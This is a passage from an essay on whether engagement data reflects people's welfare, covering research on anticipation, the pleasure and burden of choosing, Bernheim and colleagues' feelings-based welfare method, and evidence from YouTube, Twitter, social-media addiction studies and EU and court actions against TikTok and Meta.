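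In their second study, an app signalled 2,266 adults at random moments and asked how happy they felt on a scale from 0 to 100 and whether they were thinking about a future purchase. They were thinking about one 19% of the time. People thinking about a future experience were 2.4 points happier than people who weren't thinking about a purchase. When Kumar and colleagues compared people with themselves at other moments, the difference shrank to 1.2 points and fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking about goods made no detectable difference to happiness.

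This is evidence that people enjoy anticipation, because they reported the feeling before the outcome could affect it. But the effect is small, and being in a good mood might make people think about holidays. In a follow-up with over 13,000 reports of thinking about a purchase, the same people found waiting for experiences more pleasant and exciting than waiting for goods, but weren't reliably happier overall. Kumar and colleagues also collected 149 news stories about queues. In these stories, people waiting for experiences were more likely to be singing or playing games, and people waiting for goods were more likely to be smashing windows. Queues have to be unusual to get into the news, though, so these may not be typical.

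People sometimes put off a pleasure without enjoying the wait. Hagen and O'Brien (2025), in *Lost time undermines return behavior*, asked 1,000 American adults to think of two friends they felt equally close to, one they had last texted about a week ago and one about a year ago. Some participants could then text the first friend and others the second, or they could do a longer, more boring task instead. Of those who could text the first friend, 63% did, compared with 46% of those who could text the second. When participants who avoided the second friend were offered two explanations, 92% said they were waiting for the right time even though the wait was unenjoyable, and 8% said they were savouring the wait.

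In a similar experiment with 200 students, those with the long-neglected friend ended up less happy (an average of 3.44 on a seven-point scale, against 4.28), apparently because more of them had chosen the dull task. Hagen and O'Brien suggest that the students in Loewenstein's survey may have postponed the film star's kiss because "right now" didn't feel special enough, and might have spent the three days anxiously preparing.

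The 92% figure probably overstates the point, because the question offered only two answers and few people would savour a text message. Still, the experiments show that delay alone is poor evidence of savouring. People may instead wait because they overestimate how much better a special occasion will be. Hagen and O'Brien leave open whether waiting makes people better off in the end. Among people still waiting for a favourite activity after the COVID-19 shutdowns, 64% planned to hold out for a better occasion, compared with 51% of those who had first written about how any occasion can be made special. For some holiday browsers, suggesting that an ordinary weekend is good enough might therefore help more than showing another page of villas.

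### When anticipation makes the day itself less exciting

Looking forward to an event may also change how the event feels. Baucells and Bellezza (2016), in *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall*, model this by supposing that people get used to what they imagine. The pleasure at time *t* is

u(t) = v(c − r(t)) · f

Here *c* is how good the event is, or how good the person imagines it to be, and r(t) is the level they have already got used to. The function *v* turns the difference into pleasure or pain, and *f* is a discount that is stronger when the event is further away. As the person imagines the event, r(t) rises towards *c* and the thought becomes less exciting, but it also becomes more exciting as the event gets closer. Enjoyment therefore follows a U shape over time, with people enjoying looking forward most when the plan is new and again just before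 the event.

Suppose someone books a day out 30 days ahead. Let *c* be 100 units of pleasure per day, *v*(x) = x, and f = e^(−√(0.1 × days left)), and suppose the gap between *c* and r(t) closes at 5% a day.

| Moment | Pleasure per day |
|---|---|
| 30 days before | 17.7 |
| 10 days before (the lowest point) | 13.5 |
| As the day begins | 22.3 |
| As the day begins, if it is a surprise | 100 |

Over the month, anticipation brings about 448 units, and the day itself brings about 22. A surprise day out would bring about 98 units and no anticipation. The person is far better off for having waited, at least before counting memories, but the day feels less than a quarter as good as a surprise would. A system that learned only from people's reports of how the day went would learn to surprise them. With other numbers that could be the right policy, and Baucells and Bellezza identify conditions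 in which no anticipation is best.

Their own experiments, with both real and hypothetical events, support the U shape. But anticipation doesn't have to spoil what follows. In *When waiting makes sense*, Vichiengior, Ackermann and Palmer (2025) track people's opinions of a purchase from the wait until after they have consumed it, to find out when intense anticipation leaves a lasting good impression.

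Holidays seem to fit the model. Baucells and Bellezza cite two studies, published in 1997 and 2010, as showing that travellers were happier in the run-up to a trip than during it, regardless of the type of trip. The travellers may have enjoyed the anticipation, but a forecast error would produce the same pattern, because someone who expects too much of a holiday enjoys the weeks beforehand and is then disappointed. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask travellers in advance how they expected to feel each day and compare the answers with how they did feel.

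A field experiment with the Dutch State Lottery comes closer to isolating anticipation. Van Ours, Burger and colleagues gave free tickets to randomly chosen members of a survey panel, and compared their happiness with that of other members before the recipients got their tickets, while they waited for the draw, and afterwards. Having a ticket made people happier before the draw, but winning a small prize had no effect on their happiness. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the result can't be explained by cheerful people buying more tickets.

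This is the strongest evidence here that people enjoy anticipation, although the free ticket was also a present, and a duller present might have cheered people up too. It doesn't rule out a forecast error, because ticket holders may have overestimated their chances and enjoyed doing so, as they would in Brunnermeier and Parker's model. The experiment also doesn't address the moral question of whether the pleasure of a losing ticket should count as much as other pleasures. In *Let Me Dream On*, Kocher, Krawczyk and van Winden used real tickets to study the related prediction that someone who enjoys hoping may prefer a later draw. Someone who wants to put off bad news would also choose a later draw, but mood ratings taken during the wait could help distinguish the two motives.

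### The case against treating happiness as welfare

The students who would choose a practical career give designers a reason not to treat happiness reports as the truth and clicks as only a rough guide to it. Some of these students may be making a mistake, but others may care more about supporting their parents than about how they feel day to day. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that such choices aren't mistakes and that scientists have misread what people want. If so, a system that pushed everyone towards the happier option would make some people worse off by their own standards.

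The result also depends on which question the system asks. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) surveyed 561 American medical students about their choice of residency, the hospital post where they would train. Trade-offs inferred from the students' expected life satisfaction matched their choices more closely than those inferred from their expected happiness, even when the researchers added up happiness over time. Two services that record people's answers accurately might therefore rank the same options differently if one asks "how do you feel right now?" and the other asks "how satisfied are you with your life?"

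Another difficulty with adding up moments is that, according to *Back to Kahneman*, a measure of experienced utility has to capture everything relevant about each moment, and an episode's value can't depend on the episodes around it. The paper argues that episodes that meet both conditions may be hard to find. A week by the sea that someone has looked forward to for six months seems not to meet them. Kahneman and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, and require each moment's rating to include any effect of what came before or what is still to come. That works only if somebody collects ratings during the six months as well as during the week.

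They also claim less than their critics sometimes suggest. Their method applies where people have already decided, on other grounds, that how an episode feels is what matters. That decision is easy for cold water or a colonoscopy and much harder for a career. Browsing holidays falls somewhere in between. A few questions sent to someone's phone at ten in the evening could establish whether they enjoy browsing, which the click log doesn't show. But someone can enjoy looking at villas and still wish they had phoned their sister instead.

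## Experiments on the experience of choosing

Someone who reports enjoying an evening of looking at villas may enjoy thinking about a holiday or choosing one. Experimenters can study choosing separately by keeping the reward the same and changing only who picks it.

### The attraction of a further choice

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) showed people cues that signalled whether they were about to make a choice. Participants said they liked the cues that signalled a choice more than the others, even though the money at stake was the same either way. They were rating the cues, so they liked the prospect of choosing, which is a kind of savouring in which people look forward to the choice itself. That prospect also increased activity in corticostriatal regions, which link the brain's outer layer to deeper areas involved in reward. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control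 During Reward Learning* (2019) reports a similar response in the putamen, one of those deeper areas.

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023) describes a way to measure how much people value choosing for themselves. In one experiment, 36 people could either pick between two targets or take one that the computer picked. If they picked, the better target paid out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The computer's target also paid out 75% of the time at first, and people preferred to pick for themselves. The researchers then raised the computer's rate to 85% and 95%, so anyone who still wanted to pick gave up at least 10 or 20 percentage points in their chance of a payout. *A common mechanism underlying choices influence on preference and memory* (2020) cites an earlier experiment in which people gave up money to have more choices.

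People also tend to choose an option that leads to more options. In *The lure of choice*, Bown, Read and Summers (2002) asked people to choose between a single item and a pair of items, from which they would then choose one. One scenario offered two nightclubs, Diesel and Cherish. Some participants saw a third club paired with Diesel, and others saw it paired with Cherish. Each club attracted more people when it was paired with the third club. Scenarios with savings accounts and casino games showed the same pattern, even when the added option was plainly worse, for instance because it offered the same chance of a smaller prize.

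Their last study used a four-door version of the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one door, the player picks a door, and the host opens another that he knows is empty. The player's first door still has a 1/4 chance of hiding the prize. The other two closed doors share the remaining 3/4, or 3/8 each, so switching to either is better than staying. Participants were more likely to switch if they could first say "one of those two" and pick the door afterwards. Waiting to pick doesn't improve the odds, but in this case the attraction of a further choice pushed people towards the right answer. Siddiqi (2009), in *Is the lure of choice reflected in market prices?*, found that when individuals showed this bias towards further choice, trading didn't remove it from prices.

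In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Bown (2006) reports ten experiments with 2,426 participants and calls the effect "moderate but robust". But Savage (2024), in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon*, notes that nobody had directly replicated the original studies and describes a plan to do so with about 1,000 people.

Bown considers several causes, including a wish to prolong the fun, but concludes that people overuse the rule of keeping their options open, so the effect doesn't show that they enjoy choosing. The rule usually works well in nature, but less well in a shop whose owner has arranged the options. People might also believe that choosing makes them luckier, even among identical lottery tickets. Researchers had widely accepted that people believe this, but *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments that cast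 doubt on it. A travel site that puts "see 12 similar villas" under a listing might therefore get more clicks without giving anyone more pleasure.

Choosing can also affect how people feel about the wait that follows. Augustin's *More Implications of Making Choices* describes experiments by Patricia Verdugo and colleagues in which people were more curious about lotteries they had chosen than about those chosen for them, and more willing to wait for the result. A traveller might likewise look forward more to a villa they had picked themselves, which would make it harder to separate the pleasure of choosing from the pleasure of anticipation.

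### When choosing is a burden

In a well-known experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up displays of jam in an upmarket grocery shop and found that shoppers bought less from the larger one. Collins (2014), in *Not the jam study again*, argues that people should stop telling this story or heavily qualify it. The reason, according to Research Live's *New frontiers*, is a 2010 analysis by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues, which combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found that the number of options made practically no difference on average. More options increased purchases in some experiments and reduced them in others. The British Psychological Society reports that in separate experiments by Scheibehenne's group, only the need to justify a choice made large selections more of a problem.

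Choosing can be unpleasant even when there are few options. Bernheim and colleagues surveyed about 480 people in 2025 about important decisions they avoid thinking about because of how it makes them feel. Money came up most often (58%), followed by family (43%), social matters (40%), health (38%) and careers (33%). In a second survey, 71% to 84% of people thought spending more time on decisions about their finances, health or careers would improve their results. When the researchers asked these people why they didn't, 45% to 49% mentioned stress, feeling overwhelmed or a dislike of complexity. Fewer people mentioned a lack of time (28% to 39%) or procrastination (21% to 32%).

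These are people's own explanations, and "I find it stressful" may be easier to admit than "I can't be bothered". Still, many appear to accept worse outcomes to avoid choosing. A system that learned their preferences from how little time they spend on their pensions would infer that they don't care about retirement.

### Norma and the friend

Choosing can be a pleasure for one person and a burden for another, and people's choices may not show which. Bernheim and colleagues illustrate this with Norma, a character from earlier work by Kőszegi and Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She wants all of it but can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. She would prefer that someone else make the decision and give her everything.

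In an earlier version of their paper, Bernheim and colleagues give a formula that fits someone like Norma. If X is the set of options open to her and x is the one she takes, her utility is

U(X, x) = u(x) − [ max v(y) − v(x) ], with the maximum taken over every y in X

Here u(x) is what the outcome is worth to her by itself, and v(x) is how virtuous it is. The part in brackets is her guilt, which depends on how far her choice falls short of the most virtuous option she had. Suppose all the money is worth 10 to her, half of it is worth 6, and guilt subtracts 7 if she keeps everything when she could have shared.

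Suppose Nadia has the same tastes as Norma but also likes being in charge, which gives her 5 extra units whenever both options are open to her.

| Situation | Norma | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses, and splits the money | 6 | 11 |
| Chooses, and keeps everything | 3 | 8 |
| Has no choice, and gets everything | 10 | 10 |
| Has no choice, and gets half | 6 | 6 |

Both women split the money when given the choice. But Norma would be better off if someone gave her all of it, while Nadia is better off choosing.

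The proof that their choices can't distinguish them is short. If a person picks x* from X, then U(X, x*) ≥ U(X, x) for every x in X. Adding any function of the menu, W(X), to both sides gives

U(X, x*) + W(X) ≥ U(X, x) + W(X)

Since W is the same for every option on the menu, x* is still the best pick. But W does affect comparisons between menus, because it changes the benefit of having menu X′ instead of menu X″ by W(X′) − W(X″), which could be any number. An observer could therefore know what someone would pick from every possible menu and still not know which menu would be best for them. Bernheim and colleagues call this the non-comparability problem. Ruth and Hugo posed a similar problem, since none of their choices could separate hope from outcomes.

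### Choosing whether to choose

An experimenter might ask Norma whether she wants to choose at all, by letting her hand the decision to someone who will certainly give her everything. Accepting would leave her as guilty as keeping the money herself, because she could still have shared it. She would get 3 by accepting and 6 by splitting, so she refuses. Nadia also refuses, because she would get 8 instead of 11. To find out what Norma wants, the experimenter would have to take the decision away without asking her.

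Economists have often put a monetary value on making a decision by letting people avoid it. If someone is indifferent between taking $2 and doing a task that is certain to pay $3, the usual conclusion is that avoiding the unpleasant task is worth $1 to them. This works if avoiding the task causes no feelings of its own. But someone who finds it stressful to choose from a menu may also find it stressful to choose a restaurant, or to decide whether to eat out.

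Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding earlier choices doesn't solve the problem, even for people less extreme than Norma, who have separate feelings about each stage. With a single stage, let a person's utility be u(x) + π(x, M), where M is the menu and π is the feeling of choosing x from it. A menu with one item involves no choice, so π is zero there. Now take any other set of values ũ(x) and define

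π̃(x, M) = π(x, M) + u(x) − ũ(x) + f(M), where f({x}) = ũ(x) − u(x)

The new feeling π̃ is also zero on one-item menus, and ũ + π̃ equals the original utility plus f(M). Since f(M) is the same for everything on the menu, the person makes the same choices. The observer therefore can't work out u, the utility the person would get from an outcome assigned to them. If the person first chooses between menus, the observer can add a function of that larger menu instead, and so on for any number of stages. The observer can identify u by assuming that the earliest choice causes no feelings, but can't test that assumption with data from these choices.

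Asking people how happy they are would capture the feelings that come with choosing, but people have to combine many feelings into one answer. Bernheim and colleagues imagine Norman, who rates his comfort as 3 for hunger and 6 for tiredness, where higher is better. If he says his happiness is 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of tiredness. If he says his satisfaction is 5, he has given tiredness twice the weight of hunger. Only the word in the question has changed, and neither answer shows how much he cares about food and rest. This is another reason for caution about happiness measures, which are already disputed.

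### From feelings to a comparison

Bernheim and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. They first ask people what feelings each option gives or would give them, such as guilt, pride and satisfaction with the money. They then use people's choices to estimate how much weight each feeling carries. They also ask about the same feelings in situations that people didn't choose, and apply those weights.

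For the second step they use the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and treat the utility of an option as a weighted sum of the feelings it brings:

v = w₁ · guilt + w₂ · pride + …

Suppose people rate feelings from 0 to 1, and their choices imply a weight of 3 on satisfaction with the money and −4 on guilt. If Norma expects a satisfaction of 0.5 and no guilt from splitting, that option is worth 1.5. If she expects a satisfaction of 1 and guilt of 0.9 from keeping everything, that option is worth 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and the model gives an 89% chance that she will split. If someone else gives her everything, she reports a satisfaction of 1 and guilt of only 0.1. This is worth 2.6, more than either option she could choose, so the method infers that she most prefers getting all the money when someone else decides, which her choices alone would not show.

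The comparison works if a unit of guilt matters equally whether or not Norma made the decision. The feelings also have to vary enough across the choices. If guilt and money always rose together, for example, the model couldn't give them separate weights.

### Dividing a few dollars

Bernheim and colleagues tried their method online in 2021 with 2,740 people, of whom 2,365 answered the main version of the questions. In the dictator games, each person chose between two ways to divide money with a stranger. The fairer option gave the chooser $2 and the stranger between $0.50 and $2. The selfish option gave the chooser between $2.50 and $4 and the stranger nothing. The share choosing the fairer option ranged from 32%, when it helped the stranger least, to 83%, when it cost the chooser least.

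In the computer-choice tasks, a computer imposed the same divisions. In the opt-out games, people could play a dictator game or leave with $3 to $5. If they left, the stranger never learned there had been a game. After each decision, participants rated seven feelings from 1 to 5: guilt, pride, satisfaction with the money, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction.

To put the results in dollars, the researchers compared each situation with one in which the computer gave the participant some money, gave the stranger nothing and mentioned no alternative. They found that people were better off when the computer decided, even though the money was divided the same way.

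| Division | Average gain when the computer chose, alternative not shown | Average gain when the computer chose, alternative shown |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $1.03 | $0.76 |
| Fairer | $0.37 | $0.17 |

The gain on selfish divisions fits Norma's story, since people felt less guilty when they weren't responsible. People also preferred to have the computer impose a fair division, which is more surprising because choosing it themselves made them prouder. This may be partly because someone who chooses the fair option knows what they gave up. When the computer's screen also showed the alternative, the gain on fair divisions fell to $0.17, which is not reliably different from zero. So, at least for fair divisions, the burden may come more from knowing about the other option than from choosing.

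The gain was larger for selfish divisions, so a planner who copied people's choices would overestimate how much they wanted someone to impose a fair division on them. The planner would overstate the share of people better off with a fair division by 7% to just over 15%, depending on the game. These figures count only the chooser's welfare, and the stranger would presumably still prefer the fair division.

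The opt-out games show that the usual way of pricing decisions can undervalue a game by $0.90. In one game, people could keep $4 or share $4 equally. Their decisions about whether to leave implied that playing was worth $4.11 to them, but their feelings when they had to play implied $5.01. The figures were $3.87 and $4.77 in another game and almost equal in the third. Leaving made people feel bad, which discouraged them from leaving. But being able to leave also made the game less pleasant for those who stayed, and the fairer option was worth $0.42 less, on average, when people could leave.

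### How far to trust the feelings

The method depends on what people report about their feelings, and economists have traditionally preferred data on choices because people lose nothing by misreporting how they feel. Bernheim and colleagues reply that the reports don't have to be accurate. If everyone exaggerates guilt in the same way throughout, the estimated weight on guilt will be smaller to compensate. Misreporting is a problem if people exaggerate more in some situations than in others, for example to influence a policy, or if they give very different feelings the same top score of 5.

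The researchers also checked whether people adjusted their ratings to justify what they had just done. A separate group of about 190 people rated their feelings before choosing, and the results barely changed. In another check, weights estimated from the opt-out games accurately predicted choices in the dictator games. This is good evidence that the weights carry over from one kind of choice to another, but it can't fully show that they apply when people have no choice, because then there is no choice to predict.

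The dollar figures are less certain than the direction of the results. The researchers estimated the value of a dollar from imposed payments of between $2.50 and $4, and assumed that it was the same outside that range. By this measure, choosing an equal split of $2 each was worth an average of $4.34 when the alternative was to keep $4, which is more than the two people received together. A warm feeling could be worth that much, but the method might also overstate dollar values.

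The stakes were small too, and the evidence on larger decisions comes from hypothetical questions. In one, 44% of people said that a higher penalty for withdrawing their retirement savings early would make them better off if they chose it themselves. Only 19% said so if the government imposed it, and people expected to be much angrier in that case. People may therefore welcome having someone else decide when the decision would make them feel guilty, but resent it when the decision concerns their own savings.

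The method is also open to a philosophical objection, because it counts only what people feel and so leaves out anything they care about but never become aware of. Bernheim and colleagues accept this restriction and say that every definition of well-being is controversial.

### Replacing a search with one pick

Suppose a travel service is considering replacing its search page with a single recommended stay. From years of booking records, it can predict very well which stays people will choose. In the terms of the proof, it knows the best x on every menu and may change the menu. The records can't show whether the change would help, because someone who loves searching and someone who hates it may both book the same cottage.

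If the service added a "choose for me" button, counting how many people press it would help predict how many will use it, but wouldn't show how people would feel if the service removed the search page. Some people might avoid the button because it feels lazy, and others might press it and then worry about what they missed. The button could also change how searching feels for people who don't use it, as the chance to leave did in the opt-out games.

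Following Bernheim and colleagues, the service could instead give a random group of users a single pick, keep the search page for the rest, and ask both groups the same questions. Suppose users rate the stay, how interesting it was to find and how stressful it was to find, each from 0 to 1. Searching scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the single pick scores 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. For a user who gives these ratings weights of 5, 2 and −3, searching is worth 3.7 and the pick is worth 3.4. For a user who cares half as much about interest, searching is worth 3.1 and the pick is worth 3.3. The service should keep the search page for the first user and offer the second a single pick.

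The service would need to estimate these weights for each user, or at least for each type of user, whereas Bernheim and colleagues estimated one set for everybody. All the listings on a page come at the end of the same search, so a user's choice between them can't show how much the user minds the stress of searching. The service could learn more from choices between booking now and looking at another page, provided that it asked users how they expected each option to feel.

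Those expectations could be wrong. People might expect another page to be fun and find it tedious, or expect to love a cottage that turns out to be damp. The method can allow for this because it uses expected feelings to estimate the weights and actual feelings to compare the situations. To compare the search page with the single pick properly, the service would have to ask some of its questions after the holiday.

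## What deployed platforms show about engagement and value

A travel service could test a new design by asking users how they felt as well as counting their bookings. Large platforms constantly run experiments but have mostly judged the results by engagement. Some have since changed their measures, and outside researchers, courts and regulators have added evidence about what users say they want, how they feel and what they will pay.

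### YouTube's move from clicks to star ratings

A video's title and thumbnail create an expectation that the video may not meet. In a 2021 post for YouTube, Cristos Goodrow, its vice president of engineering, explains how this distorted the site's recommendations. YouTube used to treat a click as a strong sign that someone would find a video satisfying. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a thumbnail that seems to show the match, finds somebody in a bedroom talking about it, and tries another video with the same result. A system that relies on clicks would count both videos as satisfying, even though neither showed the highlights.

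In 2012, YouTube added watch time, the time people spend watching each video, to its recommendation system. Views immediately fell by 20%. Some of the fall may have come from viewers finding the right video on the first try, such as tennis fans looking for a match, but Goodrow gives no figures for viewer satisfaction before and after the change.

Watch time is also a flawed measure of value, because people watch things they later wish they hadn't. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Most viewing is never rated, so YouTube uses a model to predict the missing ratings and checks it against real ratings held out of the training data.

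Suppose YouTube shows each of three videos to 100 people, with these invented results:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched | Minutes rated four or five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan's talk with a misleading thumbnail | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Match highlights | 10 | 80 | 64 |
| Random late-night clips | 15 | 180 | 54 |

Each measure ranks a different video first. Watch time works well when a video's presentation is misleading, because viewers discover the mistake within seconds and leave. But a traveler might not discover that a hotel photograph was misleading until months after clicking on it. More honest presentation doesn't have to reduce a platform's engagement much. When YouTube demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

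Star ratings are worse at detecting habit because each one rates a single video rather than a whole evening. Someone could give five stars to each of eight videos and still wish they had gone to bed after the second. YouTube's staff seem to have known about this problem. The Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026), a campaign group's selection of court exhibits, quotes a 2024 document about teenagers that names "prolonged unintentional use" as one of the two biggest challenges for their wellbeing. According to the document, this use displaced sleep and time with friends, and the concern was greatest for short videos in an endless feed. A 2019 strategy document acknowledged that increasing how often people used YouTube each day didn't fit well with the company's work on wellbeing.

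The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, chose these passages to make a case, and its commentary sometimes claims more than they support. For instance, a 2018 document estimated that 32 million people aged 13 to 24 habitually watched for more than two hours a day. The group describes them as trapped, but the figure only measures how long they watched, and some of them may have been happy to watch that much.

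Goodrow defended YouTube at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, where a lawyer asked about its old goal of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) reports that Goodrow replied that the site aims to give people value and isn't designed to maximise time spent. Goodrow added that a lot of scrolling would mean the recommendations were failing, since people want to find something to watch quickly. This treats looking for a video as something to minimise, much as Airbnb's ranking treats looking for a stay. Many viewers probably agree, but someone who likes choosing a film more than watching it would not.

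### Tweets that hold attention

In 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked its main timeline by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the resulting timelines with what users said they wanted.

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and hid them until later. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets mixed together, reported how each tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

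Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than one from the other set about 52% of the time. Participants liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the other set's, by 0.18 standard deviations, so under the same assumption a political tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher only about 45% of the time. The algorithm's tweets also made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and somewhat happier, sadder and more anxious.

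Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement timeline than with the chronological one. An observer who relied on revealed preference would conclude that users want the engagement timeline, including its political tweets. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to users' stated preferences. This is fair for political tweets but too strong for tweets in general, where the algorithm did slightly better than the chronological timeline.

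Lerman suggests that a ranking algorithm might favour tweets that make people angry because fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones. They are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so a system that learns from behaviour will learn them best, even if nobody intends it to. The Twitter results fit this argument but don't prove it, because Milli and colleagues didn't measure how fast people reacted. Some engagement is deliberate. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people would see. Such a user might "like" a post to help its author, even if they don't enjoy the author's work.

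Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets they had collected by what each user said they wanted. This ranking showed users less anger and less hostility between political groups, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a real platform might find more civil tweets from political opponents.

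The audit covered only the first ten tweets at one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also can't show why people open the app. Participants judged tweets one at a time in a survey, so they had no reason to wonder what would come next. People might still check a timeline of mediocre tweets because they enjoy the anticipation, or out of curiosity or habit.

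Twitter could distinguish these motives by asking a random sample of users what they expect when they open the app, how they feel while scrolling, and whether they are glad they came when they leave. People who enjoy anticipation should feel good at the start even if they expect little. People who make forecast errors should repeatedly expect more than they get. People with poor self-control might expect exactly what they get and still regret coming.

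### Paying people to use social media less

Regret is more convincing when people will pay to avoid it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means using more of it today than the person would have chosen in advance.

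In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other.

To measure habit formation, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. These participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The lasting reduction suggests that use is partly a habit.

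To measure self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override it. Limits were optional, but 78% of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use across the whole group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep this feature for three weeks.

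The researchers then used a model to combine the two results. Limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, but unwanted use also strengthens the habit, which leads to more use later. With this effect included, the model implies that people would spend 48 minutes a day less on the apps, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. The estimate depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, and most of the alternatives the researchers tried made the estimate larger.

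People vary widely around this average. In a follow-up in *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 40% wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, but about 42% didn't want to change it at all. A platform that treated every long session as a sign of addiction would misjudge many of the people who didn't want to change.

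This experiment is the best evidence here for separating an unwanted pull from other motives, because people who browse for the pleasure of anticipation have no obvious reason to pay for something that stops them. Savouring could still explain some of the limits people set, since a limit that starts tomorrow doesn't restrict them tonight and lets them look forward to a more productive day. Keeping the limit doesn't rule this out, because they would have the same reason to keep it every evening. But the people who could set limits also reported losing less sleep and using their phones less mindlessly, which suggests that the limits gave them more than something to look forward to.

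The experiment provides much less evidence about the other 69% of use, which could consist of enjoyment, anticipation, curiosity or messages to friends. The researchers didn't try to divide it up or test for misleading presentation. Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. This small error concerned how much they would use the apps, not how much they would enjoy them.

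Using social media less improved the payment group's wellbeing only modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations on an index. Most of the gain came from better concentration, and the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. They also cite estimates that individual platforms are worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to Americans, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off with it.

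The results may not hold for current feeds or for people who would not volunteer for such a study. TikTok was not among the apps, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and a button hidden in a settings menu would probably have had less effect.

### Evidence from courts and regulators

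Limits also work less well when people can easily dismiss them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), part of an investigation under the EU's Digital Services Act, makes this criticism of TikTok's screen-time tools. The Commission also objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It says TikTok disregarded possible signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

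These signs also measure engagement, and they are ambiguous in the same way as clicks. A teenager who opens TikTok forty times a day might be unable to stop, or might be waiting for replies to a video they posted. It would be a better sign if a user set a limit, dismissed it when it appeared, and set it again the next morning. Even that user might just have changed their mind twice, so it would help to ask them.

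The Commission's findings don't settle the investigation. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the EU told TikTok in November 2026 to change its main feed. In the United States, the trial at which Goodrow testified ended in March 2026 with Meta and Google found liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. That decision concerned design and responsibility, so it doesn't show what share of ordinary use is unwanted.

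Lawsuits have also revealed Project Mercury, a 2020 project in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happens when people stop using Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that people who quit Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. According to the filings, Meta shut the project down because of these results. Meta denies suppressing the results and says it stopped because of concerns about the study itself, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta defends itself against discontinued report showing harm* (2025).

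If looking forward to the next visit were a large part of what people got from Facebook, those who quit should have missed it. The reported improvement in mood suggests that, for the average participant, any such loss was smaller than the gain from staying away. But participants knew they had quit, and some may have felt better because they expected to. Others may have felt worse even though the average improved. Meta would have had to ask participants what they missed in order to learn about their motives.

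Platforms can measure the effects of their designs precisely. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed court document, first reported by Bloomberg, showing that TikTok kept a safety change from 10% of its American users to measure the effect on engagement. The group included a teenager who died. Comparing random groups is the right way to find out what a change does, but withholding a safety measure from people who haven't agreed to take part is hard to defend. Comparing two harmless designs and recording how users felt would be easier to justify.

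### What Netflix can learn from a play

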